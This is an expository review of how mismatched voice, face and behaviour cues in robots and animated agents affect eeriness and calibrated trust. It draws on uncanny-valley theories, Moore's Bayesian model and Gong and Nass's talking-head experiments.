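# Persona incongruence in embodied AI and calibrated user trust

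## What a mismatched persona is and what calibrated trust means

Embodied AI is AI with a physical or animated body, such as a robot or a talking character on a screen. Its voice, face, movement, wording and role together suggest a character, which designers call its persona. Persona incongruence, or mismatch, occurs when these cues suggest different kinds of being, character, emotion, role or ability. Researchers disagree about whether mismatches harm or protect users. The disagreement is mostly about trust, particularly whether people rely on a machine as much as its performance warrants.

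The robot Futurist is a good example. On 3 December 2026 the US firm Faraday Future sent it walking down Fifth Avenue in New York, where one passer-by called it "freaky". Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* describes Futurist as an $89,000 humanoid with digital eyes and no mouth. It answers questions with the help of ChatGPT, and the firm's executive chairman, Jerry Wang, says it can speak 30 to 40 languages. The firm is pitching it first as a parenting aide that helps children with homework, and later as a host in bars and hotels.

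The robot speaks fluently from a head that has no mouth, and its visibly mechanical body does some of a tutor's work. If it gets most homework questions right and some wrong, the mismatch between voice and body might make a family doubt correct answers. It might also keep them aware that a machine is answering, so that they check the doubtful answers, or it might have neither effect.

### Kinds of mismatch

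A realism mismatch is a difference in how human the parts of a persona seem. Much of the research on it uses androids, robots that closely resemble people. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) cites work in which experimenters made one android, Geminoid HI-2, more uncanny by giving it an unsuitable voice or jerky movements. Futurist has the reverse mismatch, with human language and a mechanical head.

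Cues can also clash over social identity, meaning gender, age or accent. The voice-design software used in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) had a separate setting for each of these. The researchers had to regenerate some voices because the first result did not sound like the gender and accent they had asked for. A developer using such a tool can easily give a child-sized robot an old man's voice, on purpose or by accident. According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), people expect adult competence and an adult way of talking from an adult-sized humanoid, while a small, childlike one may lead them to expect less competence and more curiosity.

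Emotional mismatch is a newer problem, because robots now display more emotion. *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026) describes a humanoid that can cry during an emotional conversation. If it cried while speaking in a bright sales voice, the emotions would not match. A timid posture with bossy wording would be a mismatch of personality.

Gestures can contradict speech, as when a robot points left and says "right", but this does not always put people off. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes a 2013 experiment by Salem and colleagues with a humanoid robot. People found the robot more likeable and more human when it moved its hands and arms as it spoke, even if the gestures only partly matched its words. Partly matched gestures may therefore be better than none, at least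 for likeability.

A persona's role can be wrong for its setting. Vasiliu and Guarese (2026), in *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments*, tested a voice assistant that guided operators at a pharmaceutical plant through maintenance tasks. One version spoke as an experienced colleague. The other spoke in the first person as the machine the operators were servicing. Some operators called this persona cold or even aggressive. They also expected a machine talking about itself to know more about its situation than the assistant did.

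Finally, a system's appearance can suggest abilities it lacks. In October 2026, weeks before the walk down Fifth Avenue, Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid to visitors in a Brooklyn park. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) reports that a person was controlling it remotely while developers collected data. Visitors who judged the robot by its behavior were therefore partly judging its operator.

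The mismatches a user is likely to meet depend largely on the state of synthetic speech, which has changed fast. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, cloned voices sounded as real as human recordings, although the researchers had first removed breaths, hesitations and audio faults from all the clips. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Listeners' average accuracy was below chance, and they often mistook human speakers for machines too.

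Synthetic speech passes for human mainly when listeners have no human voice to compare it with, which is how people usually hear a robot. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners the same customer-service reply in an actor's voice and in a synthetic one, and asked which sounded more like a real person. Listeners picked the synthetic voice in 19% of trials; if the voices had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been about 50%. Other listeners, asked whom they would rather talk to, chose the synthetic voice in 36% of trials, and chose the best system as often as the actors.

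The typical realism mismatch has therefore reversed. A robot's voice used to reveal that it was a machine, but now it is often the robot's most human part. A developer who connects a commercial speech system to a mechanical body gets a human voice by default, whereas giving a humanlike body a robotic voice increasingly takes a deliberate decision. Mismatches of role and emotion also arise easily from how developers build voice agents. Girard and colleagues explain that in many of these agents, one component recognises speech, a language model writes the reply and a third component reads it aloud with little or no information about the conversation or the agent's role. The agent can then deliver a joke and bad news in the same pleasant tone. Fluent speech also makes it easier to overestimate a robot that is clumsy at everything else. All this is an inference from how the parts work, and a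 count of robots in use might give a somewhat different picture.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the user does, such as following or rejecting the system's advice. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still uses, distinguishes the two and treats trust as an attitude that guides behaviour but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort would outweigh the benefit.

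Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, means trusting a system too little. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do.

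Their account has three parts. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system goes from poor to excellent and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is low. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user with high functional specificity trusts some functions of a system more than others. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment.

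Calibration alone is not enough, because a user's trust can match a robot's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on each subject. Suppose a homework robot correctly answers 95% of arithmetic questions and 55% of history questions, and a child asks equally many of each. The robot is right 75% of the time overall. A child who expects 75% accuracy in every subject has well-calibrated trust in the robot as a whole, but will trust its history answers too much and its arithmetic answers too little.

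Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people can base trust on: what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). A robot's voice or face is not direct evidence of any of these, but people can draw conclusions from it about all three. Lee and See add that trust suffers when such conclusions do not fit together, and they cite research on managers whose actions did not match the intentions they conveyed. That inconsistency is a good reason to doubt a manager, but it is much less clear that people can learn anything about a robot's answers to history questions from its lack of a mouth.

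### Why a questionnaire cannot measure calibration

Most studies in this field measure trust by asking people about it. Alipour and colleagues found that most of their 53 studies used subjective measures, and that most showed participants still images or hypothetical scenarios with little live interaction. Such ratings can show that people trust one robot more than another, but not whether they trust either robot the right amount, because calibration depends on both trust and reliability and the questionnaire measures only trust. A score of five out of seven may be too low for a robot that is right 95% of the time and too high for one that is right 60% of the time. If a new voice raises the score to six, calibration improves for the more reliable robot but may well worsen for the other.

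Trust ratings also don't always match behaviour. In a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, which Alipour and colleagues summarise, participants reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they used its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. At the pharmaceutical plant, Vasiliu and Guarese found no significant difference between the two personas on their trust questions. They had also given each participant a personal password, and nearly everyone said it aloud when the assistant later asked for it. Vasiliu and Guarese had added this test out of curiosity and had not validated it, and they suspect the workers were complying with their company more than with a persona. Still, the questionnaire alone would not have shown how readily people gave the password away.

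Some researchers now measure both the trust people report and a robot's influence on their decisions. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. Its errors lowered both reported trust and its influence on decisions.

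An experiment in which the machine is sometimes wrong, and in which the researchers know when, allows a more exact description of reliance. It takes two numbers:

- *h* is the share of the machine's right advice that a user follows.
- *f* is the share of its wrong advice that the user follows.

A user who accepts everything has *h* = 1 and *f* = 1, while one who rejects everything has 0 for both. The ideal is *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, and reliance is selective when *h* is greater than *f*.

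Suppose Anna and Ben each get the same 100 pieces of advice from a machine, 80 right and 20 wrong. Anna follows 72 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones, so her *h* is 0.9 and her *f* is 0.15. Ben follows 60 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so both of his are 0.75. Each has followed the machine 75 times, so a study that counted only how often people took advice would find no difference between them, even though Anna can usually tell good advice from bad and Ben can't.

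These numbers measure reliance, so they don't measure trust directly either. Ben may know exactly how reliable the machine is on average and still be unable to spot its mistakes. But the two numbers make the dispute over mismatched personas easier to state. If an odd voice makes people follow less advice, it matters whether *f*, *h* or both fall, and the importance of each change depends on how often the machine is right.

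### The uncanny valley and social responses to machines

The idea that a nearly human machine can repel people goes back to a short 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, available in an authorised English translation as Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. Mori graphed affinity, roughly a feeling of warmth or familiarity, against human likeness. Industrial robots are near the origin because they look little like people and arouse hardly any affinity. Toy robots with a face and limbs are higher up the curve. The curve drops sharply close to full human likeness before rising again, and this dip is the uncanny valley. Later studies try to measure the uneasy feeling people have there, which is called eeriness.

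Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with veins and fingernails that looks real but feels cold and limp when someone shakes it. This is a mismatch between sight and touch, although Mori attributed the uncanny valley to overall likeness, and researchers have since proposed several other explanations. Movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face for smiling, and its designer said the smile turned creepy at half speed.

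Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a machine is moderately humanlike and people feel considerable affinity for it. He suggested that a deliberately nonhuman design could be even safer. Glasses, for example, do not look like eyes, but people find them attractive. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reads Mori as holding that androids can never become indistinguishable from people, and that only robots with a plainly artificial, humanoid form can therefore win affinity without risking the valley.

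Mori based the curve on examples and intuition, not an experiment, and Alipour and colleagues call the later evidence for the valley mixed. He was also writing about affinity and didn't address whether people would take a robot's advice, which they can believe even if they find the robot creepy.

People can also treat a machine socially while knowing it is a machine. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people apply social rules and expectations to computers, a finding they called "computers are social actors." Nobody in those experiments mistook the computer for a person. Lee and See describe related work in which dominant users preferred computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this," while submissive users preferred computers with more tentative wording. People can respond this way without full anthropomorphism, which is the attribution of human traits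 or a human mind to something that is not human.

The finding complicates any plan to protect users by reminding them that they are dealing with an AI, because they may already know it. Designers can remind users through disclosure (an explicit statement that the system is an AI) or machine cues (perceptible signs of artificiality, such as a robotic voice or exposed joints).

Different readings of this evidence lead to three views of what designers should do. The first, which draws on work such as *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, is that a machine's voice, face and movement should match, so that users don't distrust a reliable machine because it seems eerie. Schneier and Raghavan argue in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* that every talking machine should pass its speech through a ring modulator, which makes a voice sound robotic, so that people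 always know they are not talking to a human. *Humanoid Factors* recommends matching a robot's social appearance to its actual capability, so that people's expectations of it are accurate.

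## Why mismatched cues unsettle people

The argument for making a machine's voice, face and movement match starts from the claim that people find a machine eerie when its cues clash. In a study described by the psychology news site PsyPost, Broadbent and colleagues compared a robot with a humanlike face, one with a silver face and one that showed only text. People liked the humanlike face most, but they preferred no face to the silver one, which looked part human and part machine.

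This has several possible explanations. The silver face combined human and artificial features and was harder to classify than a human face or a line of text. Its human shape may have led people to expect skin. Participants also said it seemed to "lack some emotion", so they may have been reacting to the mind they imagined behind it. Each explanation corresponds to a theory of the uncanny valley, and the theories differ on which machines should be eerie.

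### Four explanations

Perceptual mismatch theories attribute eeriness to parts that differ in how human they seem, such as artificial eyes in a human face. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) separates two versions. The inconsistency version predicts eeriness both when an artificial character has human features and when a human one has artificial features. The atypicality version holds that people tolerate atypical features, such as hugely enlarged eyes, less on a humanlike face than on an artificial one. Under the inconsistency version, Futurist should seem eerie because it combines fluent speech with a mechanical head, but the atypicality version gives no reason to expect this.

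The idea of category uncertainty predates Mori's valley. Ernst Jentsch proposed in 1906 that something feels uncanny when people doubt whether it is alive or human. Eeriness should then peak at the boundary between categories, where half of viewers would call a face human and half artificial, and where they take longest to decide. An obvious robot should not be eerie, even if its parts are badly mismatched. The doubt can also arise without conflicting cues, since a figure in a dark room might cause it because there is too little to see. If this theory is right, telling people what they are looking at should make it much less eerie.

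A third theory is that eeriness comes from violated expectation. Human features lead the brain to expect other human features and human behaviour, and when the senses don't report them, the mismatch between expectation and perception is called a prediction error. An android that looks alive but moves like a machine would produce one. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, use prediction error to explain why mismatched parts are disturbing, so this theory is partly an account of how perceptual mismatch works. It also predicts that a person's experience should matter. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* argues that expertise with a category makes its odd members seem more uncanny.

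A robot's voice shapes what people expect its body to look like. In the experiment in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, people who heard more realistic robot voices imagined more humanlike bodies. They also found these voices more pleasant and less eerie than mechanical ones. A human-sounding voice was therefore not eerie by itself, but a mechanical body could violate the expectation it created. If that mismatch causes the unease, the unease should weaken as people get used to machines that talk like humans.

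The fourth theory concerns mind perception. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2012 that machines are unnerving when they seem able to feel. According to Kätsyri and colleagues' summary, participants were unnerved by machines with feelings and by humans without them. Because the study used descriptions of machines and people, the effect did not depend on a mismatched face or voice. On this account, the humanoid that cries on command could be eerie even if its face, voice and tears matched perfectly. Better matching might even make it eerier by making its feelings more convincing, while a flat mechanical voice might make it less so.

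*A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* found that seeing a stimulus for a twentieth of a second was enough to unsettle people. This suggests that people do not have to work out what they are seeing before it bothers them, although the result does not show whether the cause is a mismatch or a violated expectation.

### Moore's model

In 2012, the speech researcher Roger Moore published a mathematical model that combines category boundaries with conflicting cues. Moore explains in *Autonomous Social Agents* that the model builds on the perceptual magnet effect, in which two things near a category boundary seem more different from each other than two equally similar things far from it. Psychologists have mainly studied this effect in vowel sounds.

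Suppose a viewer judges humanness on a scale from 0 (completely machine-like) to 1 (fully human). Each cue, such as a face or a voice, gives a reading *S* that contains some noise. The viewer also knows what is typical of each category. If a category has mean *m* and variance *v*, and the noise in the cue has variance *n*, the best estimate of the thing's humanness, assuming it belongs to that category, is

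(*vS* + *nm*) / (*v* + *n*)

The noisier the cue, the closer this estimate is to the category's mean. Since the viewer is unsure of the category, they average the estimates for all the categories, weighting each by its probability given *S*. Subtracting *S* from this average gives the displacement, *D*, which is how far the viewer's knowledge of categories has shifted their perception of the cue.

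With several cues there are several displacements. If they are all alike, the cues still agree. If they differ, Moore calls the result perceptual tension and measures it as the variance of the displacements:

*V* = mean of *D*² − (mean of *D*)²

Affinity, *F*, is then

*F* = *p*(*S*) − *kV*

Here *p*(*S*) is how common such a thing is, a measure of familiarity, and *k* is how sensitive the viewer is to tension.

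*A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ueyama, 2015) adapts the model to simulate how autistic children respond to therapeutic robots, and gives values we can use to work through a case. Humans form a narrow category with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Everything else forms a broad background category with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both categories are equally likely at the start, and *k* is 150. One of the two cues is blurry (noise with a standard deviation of 0.2) and the other is precise (0.05).

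In this example, both cues are at 0.7. From the blurry cue alone, the chance that the thing is human is about 49%. The estimate is 0.98 if it is human and 0.67 if it is not, which averages about 0.83, a displacement of about 0.13. The precise cue leaves almost no chance that the thing is human, and its estimate stays at 0.70. The part of the character with the blurry cue now seems clearly more human than the part with the precise cue, although both started at the same level. The table compares this case with one closer to the machine end and one that is fully human. Familiarity and affinity are averages over the two cues, as in Ueyama.

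| Both cues at | Shift in blurry cue | Shift in precise cue | Familiarity, *p*(*S*) | Weighted tension, *kV* | Affinity, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | +0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.13 |

Familiarity can exceed 1 because it is a probability density. Affinity falls below zero at 0.7 and then climbs steeply, forming Mori's valley. Doubt about the category alone would not produce the dip, because two equally imprecise cues would shift by the same amount and create no tension.

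The equations are also awkward to apply to talking robots. If a robot has an unmistakably human voice (the precise cue, at 1.0) and a mechanical face (the blurry cue, at 0.5), neither cue shifts much, and the tension is only about a fifth of what it was at 0.7. Taken literally, the model predicts that a large, obvious mismatch should bother people less than a subtle one near the boundary. A version in which the voice affected how people classified the face might predict something different.

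Meah and Moore (2014) tested the model and concluded that misaligned cues seem to be a main cause of the uncanny feeling. But in a pilot study reported in *Familiar faces rendered strange* (2016), Chattopadhyay and MacDorman found that the original equation failed to predict how eerie people found a set of images, partly because it treated a washing machine the same way as a face. They replaced *p*(*S*) with people's own ratings of how familiar each image looked, and the revised model then followed the eeriness ratings closely, especially for human faces. However, the same participants supplied both the familiarity ratings used in the model and the eeriness ratings it had to predict, which weakens this support.

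A newer model, presented in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, explains affinity by surprise instead of tension. Surprise is how improbable a robot's features would be for a member of a given category, averaged over the categories it might belong to. Ambiguous and mismatched robots both produce more surprise. The model therefore covers three of the four theories with one formula, with violated expectation as the general case, though it may also make them harder to tell apart in an experiment.

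### Crossing faces with voices

Mitchell and colleagues (2011) ran the experiment closest to the problem of a talking robot. They combined a robot's face and a human face with a synthetic voice and a human voice, which gave two matched characters and two mismatched ones. Participants rated the characters' human likeness, eeriness and attractiveness on separate questionnaire scales. According to Kätsyri and colleagues, the mismatched characters were eerier than the matched ones.

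This design rules out the explanation that people merely dislike robot faces or synthetic voices. Each face and each voice appears once in a matched pair and once in a mismatched pair, so their separate effects cancel out. For example, if a robot face added two points of eeriness and a synthetic voice added one, regardless of pairing, the matched characters would score 0 and 3 and the mismatched ones 2 and 1, so both kinds would average 1.5. If the mismatched pairs are eerier on average, the combination must be responsible.

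Category uncertainty also does not easily explain the result, because a robot's face is still recognisably a robot's when it speaks with a human voice. And the result conflicts with a literal reading of Moore's equations, in which a wide mismatch produces little tension.

The study's main weakness is that it used only one robot and one human. Something peculiar to those two, such as a voice that suggested the wrong age or did not quite fit the lip movements, could have produced the same pattern. Showing that mismatched realism is eerie in general would take many faces and voices. Kätsyri and colleagues count the study as support but note this limit. They also have doubts about the questionnaire, in which one item asks people to place a character between "numbing" and "freaky".

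Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022) gave a photorealistic human character in virtual reality either a natural or a synthetic voice. The natural voice was the most appealing and seemed the most consistent with the character, and the researchers took this as support for perceptual mismatch. The type of voice made no difference to how much empathy people reported. But the character looked human throughout, so a preference for natural voices would explain the result equally well.

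Mitchell's 2011 experiment paired a human face with a synthetic voice and a robot's face with a human voice. Better speech technology has since made the first mismatch much smaller but has not changed the second.

### Inconsistent parts against uncertain categories

MacDorman and Chattopadhyay tested perceptual mismatch against category uncertainty in an experiment with 548 students at a US university. They used photographs of six people, a dog, a parrot and four objects (a car, a camera, a washing machine and a water lily), and a computer model of each. They then made a series of intermediate images between each model and its photograph. Some images were equally realistic in every feature, while others had one set of features that was more realistic than the rest. At the extreme, a face had real skin with computer-generated eyes and mouth, or the reverse.

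They made these images by laying the photograph over a precisely aligned model and changing its opacity, because earlier studies had problems with morphing, which gradually warps one image into another. Yamada and colleagues found in 2013 that people liked ambiguous morphs least, which seemed to support category uncertainty. But one of their morphed faces had two noses, so people may have disliked the flaws in the images rather than the ambiguity.

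Participants had three seconds to classify each image as real or computer animated, and later rated its eeriness and warmth. The eeriest human faces were the fully computer-modelled ones, which people classified quickly and with the most agreement. The most ambiguous faces, which split people closest to half and half, were less eerie by between 0.57 and 0.72 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. If doubt caused eeriness, the most ambiguous faces should have been the eeriest.

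Inconsistency made faces eerier. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay compared each inconsistent image with an evenly blended one that was equally realistic on average. Computer-generated eyes and mouths in more realistic skin raised eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations, while realistic eyes and mouths in computer-generated skin raised it by 0.13. For animals, the same combinations raised it by 0.14 and 0.24. For objects, such as a camera, the effect was negligible.

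These effects are small, and they come from still pictures, with the human faces cropped to the area between the eyebrows and the mouth. The fully computer-modelled faces are a bigger problem. They were supposed to be consistent, yet they were eerier than the faces with mixed features. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay suggest that the models contained unintended inconsistencies, because eyes, for example, are harder to model than skin. That may be true, but in *Familiar faces rendered strange* they go further and assume that any computer model people can tell from reality must be inconsistent, which makes it hard to see what result could count against the theory. For a designer, the finding means that consistency is only one consideration, because giving an animated face real skin creates a mismatch but still makes the face less eerie.

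Other studies also count against category uncertainty as the explanation. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020) used 182 pictures of real robots and people to locate the valley and the point where robots begin to look human, and their title, *Uncanny but not confusing*, states their conclusion. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites two earlier studies in which ambiguous faces near the human end of the scale produced positive feelings. Uncertainty may still make some robots eerier, but it does not seem to be the main cause.

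### What the reviews found

Kätsyri and colleagues started from 550 search results, kept 17 studies that met their standards, and counted how many supported each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Studies in support |
|---|---|
| Almost-human characters are the least liked, however researchers vary human likeness | 1 of 8 |
| More humanlike characters are generally liked more | 7 of 9 |
| Characters on the boundary between human and artificial are the least liked | 0 of 2 |
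| Characters whose parts differ in realism are liked less or seem eerier | 4 of 4 |
| Atypical features are worse on humanlike characters | 3 of 4 |

They conclude that the uncanny valley exists only under particular conditions, and that perceptual mismatch is one of them. Counting supportive studies ignores the size of the effects, and four out of four is weaker evidence than it looks. Gray and Wegner's study used descriptions and supports mind perception at least as well. MacDorman co-authored two of the others, including Mitchell's, as well as the experiment with the 548 students. The fourth, by Seyama and Nagayama, found that faces were least pleasant when the eyes and the rest of the face differed most in realism. More experiments by people with no stake in the theory would help.

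Other summaries are more favourable to the valley itself. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* reports that more than two-thirds of studies have found the effect. This is compatible with the one-in-eight figure from Kätsyri and colleagues, who left out many studies, including some with zombies among their characters, and asked whether the valley appears for every kind of human likeness. *Creepy cats* also compared nine theories and found support for configural processing, in which people perceive a face as an arrangement of features and so notice when the arrangement is slightly wrong. This theory is close to the atypicality version of perceptual mismatch, but it explains little about voices.

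Some of the disagreement comes from the questions researchers ask. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that, according to Diel's 2021 meta-analysis of the field's methods, words such as "eerie", "creepy", "strange" and "weird" capture the effect well. Likeability is a riskier measure because, as Chattopadhyay and MacDorman point out, people dislike villains without finding them eerie, and they tend to like anything more if it looks more human. A study that asks only whether people like a robot can therefore miss the effect or report it where there is none.

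Research with newer voices has begun to study mismatches in more detail than a simple split between human and robotic. For *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024), 803 people matched voices to pictures of 175 robots, using a speech system whose output ranged from heavily distorted to natural. However, they were choosing a voice that fitted each robot, and a voice can fit badly without being eerie.

The evidence supports the claim that some mismatches make a character eerier, particularly when they involve a face. It is much weaker on how large the effect is for a moving robot that talks in a modern synthetic voice. It does not yet show how mismatches affect trust, because Mitchell's participants and MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's students rated characters that gave them no advice to accept or refuse.

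## The case for making voice, face and behaviour match

Supporters of matching have to show that people trust a machine less when its cues clash, and that the clash gives them no good reason to trust it less. Evidence of unease is not enough. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, set out the argument most fully and ran the main experiment behind it. Nass had found in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers.

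### The argument from consistency

Clashing cues take more effort to process. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. Similarly, in a 1981 experiment by Green and Barber, people took longer to identify a speaker as male or female when a man said "girl" or a woman said "man". Schul and colleagues found in 1983 that students also took longer to decide whether someone would suit a job if the person's two listed traits were inconsistent.

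People also distrust others whose words and manner disagree. In 1971, Argyle and colleagues had a performer combine friendly words with a hostile manner, or the reverse, and viewers rated the performer as less sincere, less stable and more confusing. Such a clash might suggest a lie because, as Ekman and Friesen explained, people control their words well, their faces less well and their bodies least, so a liar's true feelings tend to show in the face or body. The argument for matching requires only that people react to these signs with suspicion, and that they react to machines in the same way, whether or not the signs are good evidence of lying.

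With a machine, this suspicion is usually misplaced. A robot's voice and face usually conflict because its developers got them from different places, not because it is hiding something, as a liar is. Gong and Nass use the term "modular excellence" for the practice of choosing the best available part for each modality, such as sight or hearing, often without asking whether the parts go together. One of their examples is an animated head that taught deaf children to speak. Its skin could disappear to show the palate and teeth, which a human teacher's cannot do, but its voice was recorded human speech. Another team gave an automatic translator a human face but a synthetic voice, because only a speech synthesiser could switch between languages without a human translator.

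Both choices were sensible, and neither mismatch was evidence of a bad lesson or a bad translation. A user who trusted the translator less because its voice did not suit its face would have been mistaken, and a better match might have prevented this.

### Four talking heads

Gong and Nass tested the argument on 80 students at a US university. Each student answered questions from a talking head on a screen. Its face was either a video of a drama student or Baldi, a computer-animated male head. Its voice was either the drama student's or that of a speech synthesiser called Festival. This gave two matched agents and two mismatched ones, and ten men and ten women saw each. To combine the human face with the synthetic voice, the drama student learned to mouth the words in time with the synthesiser.

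The agent asked four easy questions on subjects such as hobbies, then nine intimate ones, including what the student felt most guilty about. Students typed their answers, and the researchers counted the words. The students then rated the agent on six pairs of adjectives, such as "unreliable" and "reliable", which together gave a trust score from 1 to 7. The computer recorded how long they spent on each item of the questionnaire. In the table, the figures for all students are averages of the separate results for men and women.

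| Face and voice | Trust, men | Trust, women | Trust, all | Words per answer, all | Seconds per item, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 4.83 | 5.09 | 4.96 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 4.55 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 4.00 | 4.59 | 4.30 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 11.3 | 4.2 |

The matched agents scored 4.96 for trust on average and the mismatched ones 4.32. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The experiment crossed faces with voices, as Mitchell's did in 2011, so a general preference for human faces or voices cannot explain the gap. The effect of the voice must depend on the face, which is called an interaction. The *F* statistic is the ratio of the variation due to the interaction to the variation among students who saw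 the same agent. It would be around 1 if the pairing made no difference. For trust it was 13.27, and chance alone would produce a value that high in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The students trusted the fully synthetic agent about as much as the fully human one. Trust fell only when one part was human and the other synthetic. With only 20 students per agent, the true difference between the two matched agents could still be up to about half a point in either direction, but these results show no sign that people trusted an agent less for being obviously artificial.

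However, students disclosed much more to the fully human agent, writing 17.7 words per answer compared with 11.3 for the fully synthetic one. Answers to the human face with a synthetic voice were almost the same length as those to the fully synthetic agent. The interaction for disclosure was strong (*F* = 17.02), but it came mostly from the long answers to the fully human agent. Perhaps people open up to what looks like an ordinary video of a person, and any synthetic part makes it look less like one. The trust scores do not fit that explanation, so they are better evidence for the argument from consistency than the word counts are.

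Students also took longer to judge mismatched agents, spending about 5.1 seconds on each questionnaire item compared with 4.2 seconds for matched agents (*F* = 15.94). This fits the claim about mental effort, but the students completed the questionnaire after the conversation and may only have been unsure how to answer.

The evidence for suspicion is less direct, because Gong and Nass did not ask whether students thought the agent was deceiving them. All 80 students correctly identified which faces and voices came from a real person and which were synthetic, so the mismatched agents lost trust without misleading anyone about what they were.

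### Differences between men and women

Men and women described the agents differently. The researchers combined ratings of how disconcerting, disturbing and frustrating each agent was into a ten-point score. Women gave the mismatched agents an average of 5.6 and the matched ones 3.6, while men gave them 3.9 and 3.7 respectively. Women also found the mismatched agents stranger and felt more hesitant about confiding in them, but men did not.

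Gong and Nass had predicted such a difference, citing research in which women paid more attention to nonverbal cues. But every face and voice was male, so it is unclear whether women would react the same way to a mismatched female agent, or whether men would then react more strongly.

Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, so men trusted the mismatched agents less without finding them any stranger. This supports the case for matching because it suggests that a mismatch can lower trust even when people do not report feeling uneasy. A designer who tests a robot only for eeriness could therefore miss the effect.

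### Limits of the experiment

In a second experiment, 80 other students listened to the same four agents reading book reviews of 134 to 193 words. On a ten-point scale, students rated their understanding at 7.8 with the human voice and 5.2 with the synthetic one. They also liked the reviews more and were keener on the books when they heard the human voice. Matching voice to face made no difference to these ratings, although mismatched agents again took longer to judge and women again disliked them. When a voice is hard to follow, a designer may therefore gain more by improving it than by matching it to a face. This experiment did not measure trust, so the trust result comes only from the first experiment.

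The synthetic face and voice are also badly out of date. Baldi, the face, used an animation model from the 1990s, and both it and Festival, the voice, were obviously artificial. A robot with a current commercial voice sounds much more like the drama student than like Festival. Its closest equivalent in the table is the synthetic face with a human voice, which scored lowest for trust and received the shortest answers. But the effect may have weakened as people have got used to humanlike machine voices.

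The fully human agent also spoke only in the voice of the man on the screen. Gong and Nass assume, but did not test, that his face would have gone equally well with the voice of another man of similar age and background. The loss of trust, like Mitchell's result, may partly reflect a poor fit between the particular faces and voices used.

They also point out that audiences of the animated film *Shrek* did not seem to mind hearing the actress Cameron Diaz's voice from a computer-generated princess. They suggest this may be because the princess looked more human than Baldi, because expressiveness matters more in a cartoon, or because people scrutinise a film character less closely than an agent that asks for personal information. If the last explanation is right, mismatches should reduce trust most when users have something to lose, for example when a robot asks about their health or money.

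### Clashing personality and emotion

A robot whose every part looks and sounds like a machine is still inconsistent if its manner and its words disagree. Isbister and Nass (2000) tested a stick figure whose posture and words suggested either the same personality or different ones. When the personalities differed, the figure was less persuasive and people evaluated it more negatively. Nass and Lee (2001) used only a synthetic voice, and people considered it more trustworthy when its sound and wording suggested the same personality. A loud, rapid voice reading timid sentences, for example, would be a mismatch.

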